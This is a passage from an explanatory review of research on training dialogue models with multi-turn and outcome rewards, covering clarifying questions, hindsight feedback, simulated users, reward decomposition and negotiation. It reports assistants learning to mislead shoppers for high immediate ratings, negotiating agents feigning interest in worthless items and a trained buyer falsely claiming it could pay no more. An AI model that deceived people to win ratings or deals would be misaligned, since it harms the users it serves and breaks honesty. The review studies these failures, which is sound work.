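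The model trained on coding also asked for clarification more often on a different kind of task. The researchers gave it questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer directly on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%, so the length penalty evidently didn't teach it to ask only when necessary.

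### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight exchanges, without knowing which one it was. They rated the conversation every three turns and the document at the end.

Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. About 57% rated CollabLLM's document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model. Between turns 6 and 9, ratings of the original model fell while CollabLLM's rose. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

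This is better evidence than any of the simulated scores because people judged both the conversation and the finished work. Everyone had to complete eight exchanges, so the time saved probably came mostly from shorter or easier exchanges. In ordinary use, a good assistant might save more time by finishing in fewer exchanges.

The set-up may also have favoured an assistant that asks questions. Before the chat, each participant had to answer at least six planning questions in writing, such as who the main character was. They were then told not to paste in all their notes at once and to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions. Participants therefore had answers ready and revealed them gradually, much as the simulated users did. Someone who needs a letter written quickly may be less patient with an assistant's questions.

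### Labels from later answers

A simulated conversation is easier to score when the right answer is known. Zhang and colleagues used search questions for which annotators had recorded several acceptable answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. If four users want different answers, a direct reply can satisfy only one and scores 25%. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for three of them scores 75%.

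For each search question, the researchers compared six possible clarifying questions, and one version also included a direct answer. They trained three small models on the resulting preferences. The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 rewards finding all the wanted answers without adding wrong ones.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
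| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on immediate preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because both methods chose between the same clarifying questions. One used an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and the other used the answers that followed. Using the answers that followed gave scores between 4 and 6 points higher for every model.

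The scores for always asking probably overstate how well it would work in real use. Asking helped even when the user's question had only one meaning. For Llama 3, F1 on those questions rose from 31.2 with direct answers to 42.9 with asking. The simulated user had been given the right answer, and although the researchers rejected any message that contained it, a hint could remain. A person who types a question into a search engine usually can't supply such hints.

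Learning when to ask a clarifying question was harder. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask identified ambiguous questions with 53.7% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly, at 61.9% against 55.4%. The second skill may matter more to users, since asking doesn't help if the assistant can't use the reply.

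The method needs a list of acceptable answers, and it scores a turn using only the next exchange. Open-ended tasks such as writing a cover letter have no such list, so CollabLLM's combination of a reference text and a judge is easier to extend to them.

### Feedback after the consequences

Sometimes the important result comes after the conversation ends. A shopper may leave a chat delighted, then discover that the television doesn't have the promised resolution. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings give an assistant an incentive to mislead, because raters have to predict how a purchase will turn out and the assistant can raise its rating by making that prediction too optimistic.

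Liang and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. A language model plays the shopper, chats with the assistant and decides what to buy. It finds out whether the product meets its requirements before comparing the assistant's service with an alternative. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product, so false promises gain nothing. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, but an inaccurate simulation can still reward the wrong advice. To rate help with a cover letter, for example, the simulation would have to predict which letters lead to an interview.

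Llama-3.1-70B supplied 11,000 preferences for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. In the shopping task, the researchers measured each buyer's true utility, which is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $800 when the cheapest suitable television costs $600 gets 0.75. As the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. Both rose when they trained it on hindsight feedback.

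They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who had to find a product with a particular feature. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
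| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the outcome, although one was leading most of them to purchases they would regret. Collecting the same immediate ratings from more people would not have revealed the problem.

The study used real participants, but their purchases were simulated and the assistants' replies were written in advance. Models also supplied the immediate feedback for training, so the experiment doesn't measure how badly immediate human ratings would have misled the assistant. The task made hindsight especially valuable because the chatbot had access to the products' features and the shopper didn't, whereas a user who asks for a cover letter can at least read the draft.

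### Learning from logged conversations

A developer with a working chatbot already has many real futures on record. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, use them to avoid simulated users during training. The method repeats three steps:

1. Deploy the current policy and record complete conversations with their results.
2. Train a value function to predict the final reward from the conversation so far and the assistant's next reply.
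3. Use the value function as the reward model in ordinary single-turn training, then deploy the new policy.

Each recorded reply gets the conversation's final reward, reduced by 10% for every turn between the reply and the result. If a negotiation ends with a reward of 0.8, the reply two turns earlier gets a label of about 0.65. A useless reply in a successful conversation also gets a high label, but the value function is trained on many conversations and can learn that such replies don't usually help.

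Jiang and colleagues prove that a new policy does at least as well as the old one over whole conversations if, in every situation, its replies score at least as well on average under the old policy's true value function. In practice the value function is an estimate, so the proof gives reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it.

The researchers tested the method in six negotiation games, with Qwen2.5-7B playing both sides. They collected 400 conversations in each of four rounds. The table shows the average final reward on new scenarios, discounted so that later results count for less. The middle column comes from a version that ignored everything beyond the current turn.

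| Game | Original model | Immediate reward only | Learned value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Planning a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The value function gave the best result in five of the six games, compared with seven alternatives including the original model. Looking ahead helped most where the two sides had several things to trade. In the camping game it brought no benefit over immediate rewards, and another method did better than both, with 0.54. In several games the trained assistant learned to ask what the other side cared about and to propose a complete deal sooner, although nobody had rewarded questions directly. (The next sections return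 to rewards for deals.)

If the deployed assistant almost never asks a clarifying question, such as which job a letter is for, the records contain few examples of what happens when it does, so the value function's estimates for such questions are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the assistant to vary its behaviour during data collection, but the developer then has to correct for the difference between that behaviour and the policy's own.

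The users in these tests were also language models. The training step didn't query them, so real customers could replace them, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with people who leave halfway through or whose decision has little to do with the chat.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

The main objection to these experiments is that simulated users are too cooperative and too alike. This could bias the reward toward guessing or toward asking, depending on the simulator. In the cover-letter example, a user who patiently corrects every generic draft makes guessing look harmless, and one who always has a full answer ready makes asking look better than it is.

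Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated customers differ from people by having 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks in which a language model usually plays the customer. GPT-5.2 was the assistant for all of them. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, where a person might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, simulators politely tried another approach, while people were more likely to complain.

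These habits made the assistant look better. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people, a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, and up to 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Simulators also gave more favourable ratings than people did. GPT-5.1, for example, rated the assistant as much more human-like and overestimated how willing people would be to use it again. A reward like CollabLLM's can therefore pick up errors from both the simulated user's messages and the judge's rating.

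Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others, while the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which played CollabLLM's users, scored 72.1 overall but only 40.6 for communication style. CollabLLM used a different prompt, with explicit instructions to be vague and make mistakes, so its simulated users may have been more realistic. But changing the prompt does not reliably fix this. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some habits moved closer to people's, but the overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

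The people in that study were also playing a role, with scripted goals. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with users of a real chatbot. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals as the users in those conversations. A language model described each user's behavior, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. They measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference.

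| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |

Even strong models from 2026 were far from matching real users when they simulated users, and the gap was wider for writing, the subject of CollabLLM's human study. Larger models did not reliably do better. Most simulators resembled each other, so testing an assistant with three of them may add little variety. A mixture of two that behaved differently was closer to real users than either alone.

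The two studies got different results for simulators trained on human messages. UserLM-8b had the lowest, and therefore most realistic, score for writing in Mehri and colleagues' table, although its training data overlapped with the test. In customer service, it scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. These tasks required it to follow a detailed script, which small models trained to imitate users do badly. A simulator can therefore be realistic in open conversation but perform poorly in scripted tasks such as booking a flight.

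### Whether the difference matters to real users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unrealistic simulator can still teach useful habits. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model further trained on WildChat users' messages. Two LLM judges scored each finished conversation, and that score was the reward.

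In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against its untrained starting point, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% against the starting point and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, both statistically significant.

The problem would not have shown up in tests with the role-playing simulator alone. The next table gives judges' scores out of 100 for each assistant's conversations with the role-playing simulator and with a second realistic simulator built from different conversations.

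| Assistant | With role-playing users | With new realistic users |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Trained with role-playing users | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Trained with realistic users | 88.7 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with role-playing users but differ with the new realistic users, which neither was trained with. Developers can run this check cheaply before paying for a human study.

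Better role-playing narrowed the gap with the realistic simulator. On WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations, the assistant trained with basic role-playing beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's message and giving the simulator varied personalities, such as impatience, raised this to 61.3%. Training with the realistic simulator gave 68.4%, and training with a larger version of it gave 75.0%. A stronger role-playing model made no significant difference, perhaps because it wrote more fluently without behaving more like a person.

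Differences between the two studies could explain why the 50.6% seems to contradict CollabLLM's success with people. Suh and colleagues used a smaller policy and gave the whole conversation one score, while CollabLLM scored each reply using sampled continuations of the conversation. Suh and colleagues also used no reference text or length penalty in their reward.

The human tests differed even more. Suh and colleagues' participants compared two replies at every turn, picked one, and continued from it. Future-aware rewards are meant to correct this kind of immediate judgement, which can count against a useful clarifying question. CollabLLM's participants spent the whole conversation with one assistant and rated the result. Suh and colleagues' newer study is therefore good evidence that realistic simulators lead to replies people prefer, but it can't show which assistant would have produced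 the better document.

Realistic simulators also have a gap in their training data. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on messages that WildChat users sent to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. If those assistants seldom asked for clarification, as Zhang and colleagues observed of leading chatbots at the time, the logs contain few examples of people answering such questions. The simulator would then have little training in predicting the user's answer, which determines whether the question about the job was worth asking. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes, which would require new conversations with people.

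## Experiments that split one conversation rating among its turns

Playing a conversation forward requires a simulated user, but a developer may have only a finished conversation and a single rating of it, such as 4 out of 5. Reward decomposition addresses the credit assignment problem by splitting that rating into a score for each turn, which ordinary RLHF can then use.

### Working out what a turn is worth

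The usual starting point is the assumption described earlier, that the rating R is the sum of the values of the turns:

R ≈ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

Here a₁ is the assistant's first reply, s₁ is the conversation before it, and r is the reward model. Training adjusts r to reduce the least-squares loss:

loss = average over conversations of (R − sum of the turn scores)²

As before, each conversation gives one equation. Suppose an assistant makes three kinds of turn: a clarifying question (x), a draft (y) and an apology (z). Raters give 5 to conversations with a question and a draft, 3 to those with a question and an apology, and 4 to those with a draft and an apology:

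x + y = 5
x + z = 3
y + z = 4

Adding the three equations counts every kind of turn twice, so x + y + z is half of 12, or 6. Subtracting each equation from that total gives x = 2, y = 3 and z = 1.

Without the third conversation, the other two still show that a draft is worth 2 points more than an apology, but they no longer determine the individual values. The values 2, 3 and 1 fit perfectly, and so do 5, 0 and −2. More ratings of the same two combinations wouldn't help. The difference between y and z is enough to choose between a draft and an apology after a question, but not to decide whether to ask the question.

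More varied conversations solve that problem, but they don't help when the value of one turn depends on another. Suppose a good cover letter requires two questions, one about the job and one about the user's experience. Raters give 5 if the assistant asked both and 1 otherwise, and all four combinations of asking and not asking are equally common. The best additive fit gives each question 2 points and everything else 0.

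| Questions asked | Rating | Sum of fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Job only | 1 | 2 |
| Experience only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 4 |

In fact, one question alone is worth nothing, and the question that completes the pair is worth 4.

A reward model that reads the earlier conversation can do better, because it can give the same question different scores in different places. It could give 0 to the opening question, 4 to the follow-up, and 1 to any letter. It could also give 4 to the opening question, 0 to the follow-up, −3 to a letter that comes after only one question, and 1 to any other letter. Both versions match every rating exactly. But if the developer rewards each reply with its own score and ignores the later ones, as several of the experiments below do, only the second version would teach the assistant to start asking questions.

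### GELI: a final rating and the listener's face

In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tried the least-squares method on CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people. The conversations averaged 31 minutes and about 159 turns, counting each remark as a turn. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall, on a scale up to 100. For example, a rating of 80 split among a speaker's 80 turns averages 1 point per turn.

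To save computation, the researchers estimated each conversation's total from a random sample of its remarks. They also added a second source of information, the listener's face. An image classifier labelled the listener's expression as positive (1) or not (0), and the reward model had to predict this label as well:

loss = λ × (squared error in the conversation's total) + (1 − λ) × (squared error in the listener's expression)

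The weight λ sets the balance between the two. The researchers call this combination GELI, for global explicit and local implicit feedback. The reward model reads only the transcript, so it needs no camera after training.

Without the faces, the decomposition predicted ratings with a typical error of 13.1 points, compared with 15.7 for always guessing the average. Two older decomposition methods, IRCR and RUDDER, did worse than guessing the average. IRCR gives every remark the conversation's normalised rating, and RUDDER scores a remark by how much it changes a prediction of the final rating. But even the best decomposition gave almost the same score to every remark, which is little help to a policy choosing what to say. Adding the faces barely changed the error, at 13.3 points, but made the scores vary more.

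Lee and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a language model from 2023, with each reward model. Three hundred crowdworkers read part of a CANDOR conversation with several possible next replies and ticked every reply that fitted a description. The table gives the percentage of cases in which workers ticked the reply from each source.

| Source of the reply | Emotional connection | Positive feelings | Would talk to it again | Makes sense |
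|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the recording | 16.0 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 2 before this training | 30.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 80.3 |
| Trained on decomposition alone | 21.3 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69.0 |
| Trained on faces alone | 22.7 | 25.3 | 26.0 | 90.0 |
| Trained with GELI | 39.7 | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.7 |

Splitting the rating among turns made Llama 2 worse on all four measures. GELI's lead over the original model is large, but it comes from a single training run.

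The workers' judgments may not reflect how well a reply worked in conversation. In the top row, they judged the real people worse than Llama 2 before any of this training, probably because the people's replies are transcribed speech such as "Uh huh. Yeah", which sounds fine in a video call but reads badly. The workers also judged one reply at a time, whereas the original rating measured how someone felt after half an hour of talk. The study provides no evidence that anyone would feel better after half an hour with the trained model.

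### Asking a language model to divide the rating

A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), replaces the regression with a prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini, with no extra training, is given the transcript and the final rating and asked to divide the rating among one speaker's remarks. Each remark's score can be positive, negative or zero, and the scores should add up to the rating. In a second version, o3-mini also gets written descriptions of how the listener reacted, covering 17 features such as pitch, gaze, nodding and smiling. A small reward model is then trained to predict these scores from the text alone, and the policy is trained on its predictions.

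This removes the need for a hand-written rule such as "a positive face counts as 1". It also draws on what o3-mini has learned about conversation. In one example, a speaker asks, "have you finished college?" o3-mini scored the question as neutral or slightly positive from the transcript alone, but clearly negative when it also had the listener's reactions. The researchers suggest that the listener may have looked uncomfortable, which is plausible, but nobody confirmed this with the listener.

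The reported error in the totals was about 5 points, compared with 13.3 for GELI. This is weak evidence of a better split, because the training scores came from a model that was given the total and told to match it. A split that assigned the whole rating to a greeting could have an equally low error.

The researchers again trained Llama 2 and had crowdworkers tick replies. They used CANDOR and ESConv, a set of emotional support conversations between people.

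| Reward used in training | CANDOR: would talk to it again | CANDOR: makes sense | ESConv: would talk to it again | ESConv: makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 94.3 | 17.1 | 92.0 |
| Decomposition alone | 2.3 | 69.0 | 12.0 | 62.0 |
| GELI | 23.3 | 87.0 | 31.1 | 92.0 |
| o3-mini, transcript only | 20.0 | 93.7 | 31.1 | 83.0 |
| o3-mini, with reactions | 21.3 | 94.7 | 39.9 | 77.0 |

On CANDOR, the new method performs about as well as GELI, and its replies make sense more often. On ESConv, workers were most willing to return to the version trained with listeners' reactions, even though its replies made sense less often. On a third dataset, of synthetic conversations, the transcript-only version did slightly worse on several measures than Llama 2 without the training. These results also come from single training runs, and the researchers warn that small changes to the prompt can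 change the turn scores considerably.

### Sotopia-RL: scores that need not add up

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses Sotopia, a set of simulated social situations in which two speakers each have a private goal. In one, two campers have a single blanket on a cold night, and one has to persuade the other to share it. GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and scores each speaker's success from 0 to 10. It then rates how much each utterance contributed, and the researchers rescale these ratings to run from 0 to 1.

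The researchers compared four ways of turning these judgements into rewards. Suppose the final score is 9, and two utterances have contributions of 1 and 0.5.

- Uniform: every utterance gets 9.
- Singular: GPT-4o picks the most important utterance, which gets 9, and the other gets 0.
- Scaled: the utterances get 6 and 3, which add up to 9.
- Direct: the utterances get 9 and 4.5, with no fixed total.

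For each set of scores, the researchers trained a reward model to predict an utterance's score from the text up to that utterance. They then used these reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model already trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. They also tested each reward model without training Qwen further, by using it to pick the best of several replies from that starting model. The table gives goal scores on 14 hard scenarios, judged by GPT-4o.

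| Scores for utterances | After training | Choosing the best of several replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| Uniform | 5.61 | 6.79 |
| Singular | 6.64 | 7.07 |
| Scaled | 6.74 | 7.20 |
| Direct | 7.21 | 6.97 |
| Direct, three qualities averaged | 7.81 | 6.85 |

The last row averages scores for the goal, the relationship between the speakers, and what the speaker learned. Among the versions based on the goal alone, only direct scoring improved the policy. Scaled scoring, which keeps the additive assumption, left the policy's performance unchanged.

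But the order is almost reversed in the right-hand column. If direct scores were simply more accurate, they should also be better for choosing between replies. Differences of 0.2 on 14 scenarios may be due to chance, but the reversal suggests that something besides accurate credit contributed to the gain. One candidate is length, since the average utterance grew from 37 words in the starting model to 77 in the final one.

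A better-controlled comparison tested the effect of hindsight, keeping the other training settings the same. When GPT-4o scored each utterance after seeing only what came before it, the trained policy reached 6.69, slightly below the starting model. When GPT-4o saw the whole conversation, the policy reached 7.81, so knowing how the conversation turned out evidently helped.

Training on three qualities instead of one raised the model's score by 0.6 points when GPT-4o judged the conversations, but by only 0.09 when people did. The human annotators scored 28 conversations for each method, without knowing which was which. They gave the final model 5.89, the version trained only on direct goal scores 5.80, and an earlier method, Sotopia-π, 5.41. GPT-4o's scores were 7.81, 7.21 and 6.84, respectively.

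The reward also left out some things that matter. The average score for keeping secrets, which runs from −10 to 0, fell from −0.09 to −0.61 on the full set of 90 scenarios. Even correct credit assignment can reward bad behaviour because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a misleading claim may help someone win a negotiation and would then receive credit for the win.

### Turns that need each other

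*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where one turn's value depends on another. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. The rule adds the members one at a time and gives each one its average improvement to the result over all possible orders. For the two questions about the cover letter, whichever comes first adds 0 and the other adds 4, so each gets 2.

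To apply this to a conversation, *SAVOIR* deletes some of the assistant's utterances along with the partner's answers to them. Simulated speakers then continue from what is left, and a judge scores the results. Trying every combination would take 2ⁿ versions for n utterances, or about a million for 20. The researchers therefore sample at most 200 combinations, continue each twice, and fit the utterance values by weighted least squares. This regression resembles the one at the start of this section, but the researchers choose which combinations to observe, so they can fill gaps like the missing third conversation.

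Scoring one conversation can take up to 400 simulated continuations. The deletions can also leave odd transcripts, such as one in which the assistant refers to a job that nobody has mentioned. Because the assistant continues the conversation after a deletion, it can ask the deleted question again, so a question it would have asked anyway may earn little credit.

In the cover-letter example, the Shapley values are 2 and 2, the same as in the additive fit. They divide the credit fairly afterwards, but an assistant that has already asked about the job needs a value of 4 for the other question. The *SAVOIR* reward model takes the earlier conversation as input, so it could in principle learn such differences, but the scores it is trained on average over them.

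Feng and colleagues report a goal score of 7.18 on the hard Sotopia scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, against 6.68 for Sotopia-RL. Yu and colleagues report 7.17 for their own Sotopia-RL in the same setting. That figure reduces the lead to 0.01, so the Sotopia results don't yet show that the extra computation is worthwhile.

### Emotional support with a score after every turn

Some recent methods avoid splitting a rating by having a model track the user's state throughout the conversation. In *MICA*, which first appeared in March 2026 as MAPO, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to support simulated users in distress. A judge model tracks how much understanding, comfort, and confidence to act the user still needs, with one number for each. Together, the three numbers give the user's distance from having every need met, and each reply's reward is the amount by which it reduces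 that distance.

If the distance goes from 10 to 9 to 5, the rewards for the two replies are 1 and 4. Like the advantages described earlier, these rewards add up to the total change. *TRACE* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that use software tools. It scores each step by the change in the estimated chance of success, so adding unnecessary steps cannot increase the total.

A reply may still matter mostly for what it makes possible later, so *MICA* mixes two signals in equal parts. One is the reply's immediate reward, compared with all the other replies in four conversations from the same opening. The other is its return, which is its own reward plus later rewards discounted by 5% per turn. In the example, the reply that earned 1 has a return of 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8. The method compares returns only between replies at the same turn number, because returns depend heavily on how far the conversation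 has gone. By turn 5, however, the four conversations may be about different things, so this comparison is rougher than one between replies to the same history.

The test, EMPA, has 30 cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro as both user and judge. Scores are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Before training | One reward per conversation | Immediate rewards only | *MICA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
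| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The reward per conversation was the sum of the same turn scores, so the gap between that column and the others comes from how training used the scores. In a separate test on the two smallest models, the mixture also beat each of its two parts. Replacing the judge used in training with either of two other models changed the results by less than 3 points. In one test with Qwen3-8B, rewarding the remaining distance instead of the reduction removed nearly all of the gain, probably because the remaining distance depends mostly on earlier turns.

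In *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user rates how upset it is and how willing it is to engage after each reply. Training combines the change in these ratings at each turn with a reward for the final state. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means no change and 100 means the best realistic outcome. In some scenarios, the user pushes for something the assistant should refuse, and the assistant succeeds if it calms the user while still refusing. Scores also rose on two outside tests of emotional skill, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to please one simulator.

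*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) reports smaller gains from training on changes in the user's state of mind. When users were asked for a donation, for example, the share who agreed rose from 43% to 46%.

These methods need a model that can read the user's state after every message, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is hard to get outside a simulation. A developer who has only a rating from a real user cannot use these methods.

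### Whether the turn scores are right

Most of this evidence concerns the trained policy, which can improve even when the turn scores are wrong. For example, a reward model that simply favours warm, detailed replies may produce an assistant that people like, even if the model credits the wrong turns for a conversation's rating.

The most direct check on the turn scores is in an appendix to *Sotopia-RL*. Four people labelled every utterance in 20 conversations, and the researchers compared their labels with GPT-4o's. Correlations between GPT-4o and each person ranged from 0.64 to 0.77 and averaged 0.71. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 and averaged 0.82. GPT-4o came fairly close to human agreement, but the sample is small and the researchers had already refined their prompt using other human labels. Some of the agreement may also come from easy cases, such as goodbyes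 that contribute nothing.

For GELI and its successor, the nearest equivalent is whether remarks score higher when the listener looks pleased. GELI scored those remarks 0.063 higher, which is unsurprising because it trains on faces. When o3-mini scored remarks from the transcript alone, the difference was −0.001, so its scores had essentially no connection with the listener's expression. Adding descriptions of the listener's reactions raised the difference to 0.012. A method that finds the remarks people enjoyed should produce a larger difference than that, although a smile doesn't prove that a remark improved the conversation.

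Feng and colleagues report that expert annotators found *SAVOIR*'s reward model better at assigning credit. The evidence for *MICA* is that different judge models tend to score replies in the same direction, but they could be making the same mistakes. In one example conversation in the paper, about a user who has learned to parallel park, the judge gave identical scores to 11 of the first 12 replies, so its scores can hardly show which reply helped most.

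Researchers could run a larger check on InterMT by hiding its turn labels, inferring them from its conversation labels, and comparing the inferred labels with the hidden ones. The result would probably overstate how well the method works, because the same annotators gave both kinds of label.

Even a perfect match would show only that a method's scores agree with people's judgments, and people can be wrong about which turn mattered. To test how much a turn affected the rating, researchers could remove or replace it, have new participants continue from there, and check whether the average rating changes by the amount the turn's score predicts.

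## Training experiments that reward the result of a conversation

Developers who reward the outcome of a conversation don't need to collect ratings or split them among the turns. They can base the reward on the price two traders agree on, a student's correct answer, or an airline's record of a changed flight. They still have to choose which result to reward, and a policy may find ways to reach it that don't help the person it is talking to.

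### Bargaining for points and prices

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls through conversation. Each side had its own hidden values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and an agent's reward was the points it won, or zero if the two sides failed to agree. Its training partner was a fixed model that imitated people, because the messages drifted away from human language when both sides learned. The strongest agent, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message, averaged 8.3 points against the imitation model. With people, it averaged 8.0 points per completed deal, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model, but only 57.2% of its conversations ended in a deal, compared with 76.5%. When failed deals were counted as zero, it averaged 4.6 points and the imitation model 4.7. People often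 chose to leave with nothing rather than give in to an agent that kept repeating the same demand, whereas the simulated partner had seldom walked away. The agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them, so that they could give them up later as a "compromise".

Recent work uses much the same reward with far stronger models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over products listed on Amazon. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's lowest acceptable price is C and they agree on P, the buyer's reward is

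R = (B − P) / |B − C|

limited to between −1 and 1. A conversation without a deal earns 0. Offering more than the budget, or breaking the required format, ends the conversation with a reward of −1. In some scenarios C is higher than B, so every possible deal loses money and the buyer should walk away.

The same model, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, played the seller. Software around it blocked any price below C, since otherwise the buyer could have learned to profit from the seller's mistakes. The table shows results on 128 products kept out of training, with four conversations for each.

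| Buyer | Average reward | Deals reached | Share of the possible saving, in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |

Early in training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. Between the 12th and 20th rounds, its offers were so low that many sellers walked away. It then raised them, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of deals. Liu and colleagues credit this last phase to better persuasion, though some of the improvement may come from familiarity with one seller. When GPT-5.4 played the seller instead, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41 and it reached a deal only 75% of the time. GPT-5.4 as buyer reached a deal with that seller 91% of the time but earned a reward of just 0.18, so the trained buyer still scored higher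 under the reward formula despite closing fewer deals.

Small models trained on other bargaining tasks changed similarly. According to *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), the untrained models often gave away too much after a first refusal, while the trained ones conceded more selectively. In the game with books, hats and balls, good play means keeping the items you value most and giving up the others, which can leave both sides better off.

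A reward for the final profit can also reflect decisions that no single message reveals. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a seller has too few messages to bargain fully with every buyer, so it has to decide whom to pursue. Untrained models tended to focus too heavily on the highest early bid, even though another buyer might have had a bigger budget.

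### What a good price leaves out

In one of the Amazon negotiations, the buyer had a budget of $56. Before training, it opened at $50 and soon paid the full $56, for a reward of 0. After training, it opened at $10, rose to $30, told the seller "I can go no higher", and got the product for $30. If the seller's limit was $20, the reward would be 26/36, or 0.72. The buyer's statement was false, since it could have paid $26 more, but the reward depends only on prices, so a buyer who paid $30 without lying would have earned the same.

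*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how this kind of reward affects honesty. In each round, a buyer and a seller each send a message and a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B using its own share of the available gain as the reward, or zero if there was no deal. GPT-5.2, which had access to both sides' true limits, then rated the model's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest).

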